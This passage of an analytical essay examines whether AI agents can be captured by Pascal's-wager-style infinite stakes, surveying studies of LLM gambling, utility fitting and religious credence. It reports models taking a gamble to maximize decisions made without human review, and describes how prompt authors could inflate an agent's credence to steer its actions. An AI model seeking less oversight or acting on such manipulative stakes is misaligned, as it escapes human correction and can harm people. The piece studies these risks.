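In the first row, the agent protects humanity even though the wager dominates its decisions. It would do the same if just over 50.01% of future people went to heaven, because a long future contains so many more souls than $1 billion of missionary work can reach. If every later century had the same 1 in 6 chance of catastrophe that Sampson's list gives this one, and each catastrophe ended humanity, our species would last about another 500 years on average, so the sixth row doesn't require any prophecy about the end of the world. The last row supports the reviewer's interest in the church, since an institution that passes on the faith can affect every later generation.

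The second row is alarming because, if most people go to hell, the agent should want fewer people and would have reason to *raise* the risk of extinction. *Be Fruitful, but Do Not Multiply* argues that some common beliefs about hell, combined with a cautious decision principle and a moral principle, imply that having children is always wrong. Sampson's own scenario raises this problem. About a hundred billion humans have lived so far, so trillions can go to hell only if humanity has a long future. Preventing extinction could therefore make possible the religious catastrophe he describes.

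A cautious agent would not be sure which row was correct. If it split its credence between the first row and the second, it would fund AI safety only if its credence in the first were above 50.05%. An agent slightly more pessimistic about who goes to heaven would fund the missionaries, and if its credence in the first row fell below 50%, it would also count human extinction as a benefit.

Diminishing returns could lead the agent to split the money. Suppose each doubling of either budget added a fixed amount of value, with the two amounts in the 1,000-to-1 ratio from the first row. The best split would then give about $1 million to missionaries and the rest to AI safety. But if God would prevent extinction anyway, AI safety would have only finite value, from the 99% chance that the religion is false. The agent would then move as much money as it could to the missionaries.

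## How present AI systems respond to infinite stakes

The agent with a billion dollars follows the wager because it only maximizes expected value. Most AI systems in use in 2026 rely on large language models, which developers did not build around that rule. No published study appears to have tested whether the promise of an afterlife can control such a system's decisions. Researchers have studied parts of the question separately, including how consistent models' preferences are, how models gamble, and how probable they consider religious claims.

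### What training produces

In the strict sense, a large language model is a function. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) explains that it takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each possible next token. The model does nothing until somebody embeds it in a larger system such as a chatbot. That system draws a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the system always takes the most likely token.

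Developers first train a language model to predict existing text. They then use reinforcement learning, scoring the model's answers and adjusting it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The model need not contain anything like the three-part agent's rule of picking the action with the highest expected score. The scores used in training are finite, and the model doesn't have to calculate them when it answers a user. Writing that heaven is infinitely valuable doesn't put an infinite term into the calculation that produces the model's next word.

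Training could still produce a model that reasons about which action best serves some goal, because such reasoning often earns high scores. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) argues against expecting this by default, because only a tiny fraction of the ways a complex system can behave involve optimizing one fixed quantity. On this view, making an AI act as an optimizer should take considerable effort. The argument is weaker than it sounds, since systems that write fluent English are also a tiny fraction of possible systems, and developers have trained those.

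A programmer can bring a system closer to a maximizer by wrapping the model in a planning program. The program prompts the model for possible actions, outcomes, probabilities and scores, then multiplies the probabilities by the scores and takes the action with the highest total. The system then follows the expected-value rule even if the model alone would not.

Models told to maximize a number do not always do so. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), models were told to maximize their own payoff, and sometimes had to choose between an action that did so and a query that lowered their payoff but benefited the group. Anthropic's Fable and Opus models answered every question about the payoffs correctly. Fable still chose the query in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so lowered its own payoff, and Opus did in 46.3%.

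Developers can also train the calculation in directly. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, found that small models often act against probabilities they have just stated. They trained models to act whenever the probability of an event reaches

*p*\* = cost of acting needlessly / (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act)

If needless academic support for a student costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, a model should offer support once the chance of dropping out reaches a threshold, *p*\*, of 9.1%. The training made small models much more coherent, including in subject areas they hadn't seen. If failing to act carries an infinite loss, as with hell, the same formula sets *p*\* to zero, so any positive probability is enough to justify acting, as in Pascal's wager. The training only covered thresholds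 between about 9% and 91%, and nobody knows whether the models would follow the formula down to zero.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

A model might also have preferences so consistent that it behaves like a maximizer without any instruction to do so. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such preferences in 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked each model again and again which of two it would prefer. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and a variance σ² to allow for inconsistent answers. Under this scheme, the probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

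Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has an average utility of 2, *y* has 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

The fit improved as models grew. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle in which the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues also asked about lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100, and found that more capable models gave a lottery a value closer to the average utility of its outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their own highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, compared with 100% for a perfect maximizer.

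In the fitted curves, utility often followed the logarithm of the quantity of a good, such as lives saved. Suppose an agent can take 10 units for certain or gamble on a 0.05% chance of a larger prize, getting 1 unit if the gamble fails. If it values every unit equally, it will gamble only when the prize exceeds about 18,000 units. With logarithmic utility, the prize must exceed 10²⁰⁰⁰ units. Such an agent would refuse most Pascal's muggings, but not stakes like Yudkowsky's 3↑↑↑↑3 or an infinite heaven, because a logarithm has no upper bound.

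Mazeika and colleagues also offered models a choice between $1,000 immediately and a different sum up to five years later. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, made choices that fitted a hyperbolic discount curve, on which a reward *n* months away gets a weight of 1/(1 + *kn*) for some constant *k*. These weights shrink too slowly to keep the value of an endless heaven finite, as did the weights of one half, one third and so on in the earlier example.

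Both calculations extrapolate the curves far beyond the data. A curve that describes choices about five years may be no guide to choices about eternity, and a model that answers "A" or "B" about imaginary worlds may not act on the preferences those answers express.

### How models gamble

Older models often gambled the way people do. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that the wording of a choice affected the answer, more in some scenarios than in others. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared 20 models and found that reasoning models tended to maximize the expected payoff, while conversational models were less rational and more sensitive to the order and framing of the options.

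Models differ in how closely they follow expected value when offered a gamble. According to *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5-nano took 99.9% of gambles with a higher expected value than the sure option and 0.2% of those with a lower one. The older GPT-4o-mini took 83% and 54%, respectively.

The most recent results come from the research organization Rethink Priorities. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave nine models choices between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds, then found the sure amount at which each model switched. They conclude that newer models are more consistent because they increasingly just compute the expected value. Earlier models also came closer to the expected value when they could see all the options together or write out their reasoning, both of which make the computation easier.

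Stakes still made a difference. The table shows how far below the gamble's expected value a sure payment could fall before the model stopped preferring it:

| Model | Gamble worth $10 on average | Gamble worth $10 million on average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |

Sonnet 5 would therefore prefer a certain $7.6 million or so to the larger gamble. Two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of the expected value at every level of stakes. Becoming more cautious as stakes rise is the opposite of what Pascal's wager requires, but these gambles always had a 50% chance of success.

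In realistic scenarios, most models kept maximizing whatever number the prompt contained. One scenario offered an AI system a gamble over how many of its decisions it could make without human review, either 80 in every 100 or 10. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol calculated an average of 45, compared it with a guaranteed 34 and took the gamble. Claude Opus 5 chose even a guaranteed 14 over the gamble, writing that expected autonomy was not the right thing to optimize. It was strongly risk-averse in six of the thirteen scenarios. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that models' written reasons may not be what drives their choices.

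If a model tends to maximize whatever number is in its prompt, that could matter for the wager, because whoever writes the prompt chooses the number. If the prompt counts souls saved, the model might try to maximize that count, as it did with unreviewed decisions.

### A game with infinite expected value

The closest thing to a test of infinite stakes uses the St. Petersburg game, in which the prize doubles with each coin flip until heads appears. The game's expected value is infinite, so a maximizer that valued every dollar equally would pay any finite price to play. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*.

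At a temperature of zero, 25 models named a finite sum, with a median of $20. At 0.7, 26 did, with a median of $10. The models could do the mathematics, since Huang and colleagues excluded those that failed to calculate the expected value. But the prompt gave 10, 20 and 100 as example answers, which may have led the models to bid low.

A second version of the game stopped after 20 flips and paid 2²⁰ dollars if heads had not appeared. Each of the 20 possible winning flips adds $1 to the expected value, and the final payment adds another, for a total of $21. Most models bid exactly $21. Yet the original game is never worse than the shortened one, because a player who gets no heads in 20 flips wins at least twice as much in the original. Many models therefore bid more for the worse game. They seem to have switched from expected value to some other method when the expected value was infinite.

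Huang and colleagues also asked the models to calculate the expected value before bidding. Five of the 28 then bid an infinite amount, as a simple expected-value maximizer would. The bids were imaginary, so the models had no money to lose.

None of these experiments gave a model a choice between a sure gain and a tiny stated probability of a vast prize. Mikaelson and colleagues identify the lack of such tests as a gap that matters for safety. Perhaps the closest evidence is that Qwen3-8B almost always gambled at astronomical stakes before Zhang and colleagues trained it to be cautious.

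### Credence in spirits and religions

Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, asked six models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely explanations of events in a fictional village were. A recurring fever, for example, might come from conditions in the goat pens or from the spirits of the burial ground. When nobody in the story vouched for the spiritual explanations, the models' average credence in them ranged from 0 to 7.

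Testimony hardly changed this. One villager had correctly forecast the river in 18 of 20 weeks, and another in only 10. Five of the models rated a natural explanation 18 to 30 points more credible when the better forecaster supported it than when the worse one did. For a spiritual explanation, the difference was never more than 6 points.

When Guan asked models about religious beliefs directly, their confidence averaged between 2.1 and 3.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.5 to 6.1 for scientific beliefs. The models were not the newest available, but their answers suggest doubt rather than denial, which is enough for Pascal's argument. Five of the six models averaged above zero for the spirits. The sixth, Qwen3.5-27B, averaged 0.0, but a model that assigns a hypothesis a one-in-a-million probability might also answer 0 on this scale.

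The probability also depended on the role the prompt gave the model. When Guan asked the same models to answer as lifelong residents of a village where people believe spirits exist, their starting credence in the spiritual explanations rose to between 26 and 63. Someone who can write an agent's instructions may therefore be able to raise the probability the agent uses without giving it any evidence.

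It is also unclear what these numbers measure. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a language model's internal probabilities are about the next token, not the strength of a belief. The paper suggests building a measure of credence from how likely the model is to assent to a claim. The number a model reports when asked could differ from that measure, and either could differ from the probability implied by the model's actions.

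### Asked about the wager itself

There seems to be no controlled study of how models answer Pascal's argument. The AI vendor Opper has published a demonstration, *What would be your decision regarding Pascal's wager?*, in which six models had to vote for belief or unbelief. Four voted for belief at first, but three of them switched after the models read one another's answers, and only Grok 4.3 still accepted the expected-value argument. Opper reports that in a second session without fixed options, all six models, five of them from the first session, rejected the wager.

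These sessions were each run only once, so they cannot show how often any model would accept the argument. The reversals suggest that a model's answer depends on the format and on the text it was just given.

The models rejected Pascal's wager on the familiar grounds that there are many possible gods, nobody can believe at will, and infinite values break the arithmetic. None of these objections would protect a machine that maximized expected value, so a model can argue well against the wager and still be vulnerable to it.

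### What a developer asks for

Some developers publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* generally favors good judgment over strict rules, but it favors rules when errors would have severe consequences, when a model's own judgment may not be robust, or when a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. A mugger who promises endless bliss creates all three problems, and Miller and colleagues' paperclip AI had the same reason to become immune to threats.

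Claude's firmest rules are its hard constraints, a short list of things it should never do. According to *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, they include helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties and helping to kill or disempower most of humanity. In decision-theoretic terms, a hard constraint removes an option before the agent ranks the others, so no reward can justify choosing it. This would rule out helping to cause human extinction, even for an agent that expected most future people to go to hell.

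Anthropic also doesn't require Claude to refute the argument before declining to act on it. In a passage quoted in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic says it is more interested in ethical practice than in ethical theorizing, and hopes Claude can act well without settling difficult philosophical questions. Yudkowsky took much the same attitude to Pascal's mugger.

Most of what a captured agent would do breaks none of the listed constraints. For example, it might recommend a religion to every user or spend its budget on missionaries. The constitution's guidance on even-handedness is more relevant, although the passage quoted in the first commentary concerns people across the political spectrum. The same principle, applied to religion, would count against campaigning for one faith, however high the expected value of doing so. These documents describe how a developer wants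 a model to behave, and its actual behavior may differ.

### Answering and acting

A model's opinion of the wager is weak evidence of how it would act as an agent. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices implied it valued lives in some countries more than lives in others, and they say the model may deny this if asked directly. Mikaelson and colleagues say that answers about lotteries may not predict behavior in realistic tasks. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) says it is an open question whether a model treats such a task as hypothetical or real. This distinction matters for people, who become more cautious as real stakes rise but not as hypothetical stakes do.

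To test this directly, a researcher could give an agent a budget and an ordinary job, then send it a message promising a supernatural reward for part of the money. The researcher would vary the size of the reward while keeping the message equally believable. An agent that paid only when the promised reward was large would be behaving like Pascal in Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging", while one that paid the same share regardless of the reward's size would merely be gullible.

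Such a test would need to cover the whole system, because a planning program can accept a wager that the model inside it would reject. Suppose the program must choose between a clinic, which is sure to give a village 300 extra days of health, and a shrine, which would give it 10,000 if spirits caused the fever. The program prompts the model only for the probability of spirits, and the model outputs 4%, which is within the range that Guan found. The shrine is then worth 0.04 × 10,000 = 400 days, so the program builds it, even though the model might have rejected the shrine if prompted to choose.
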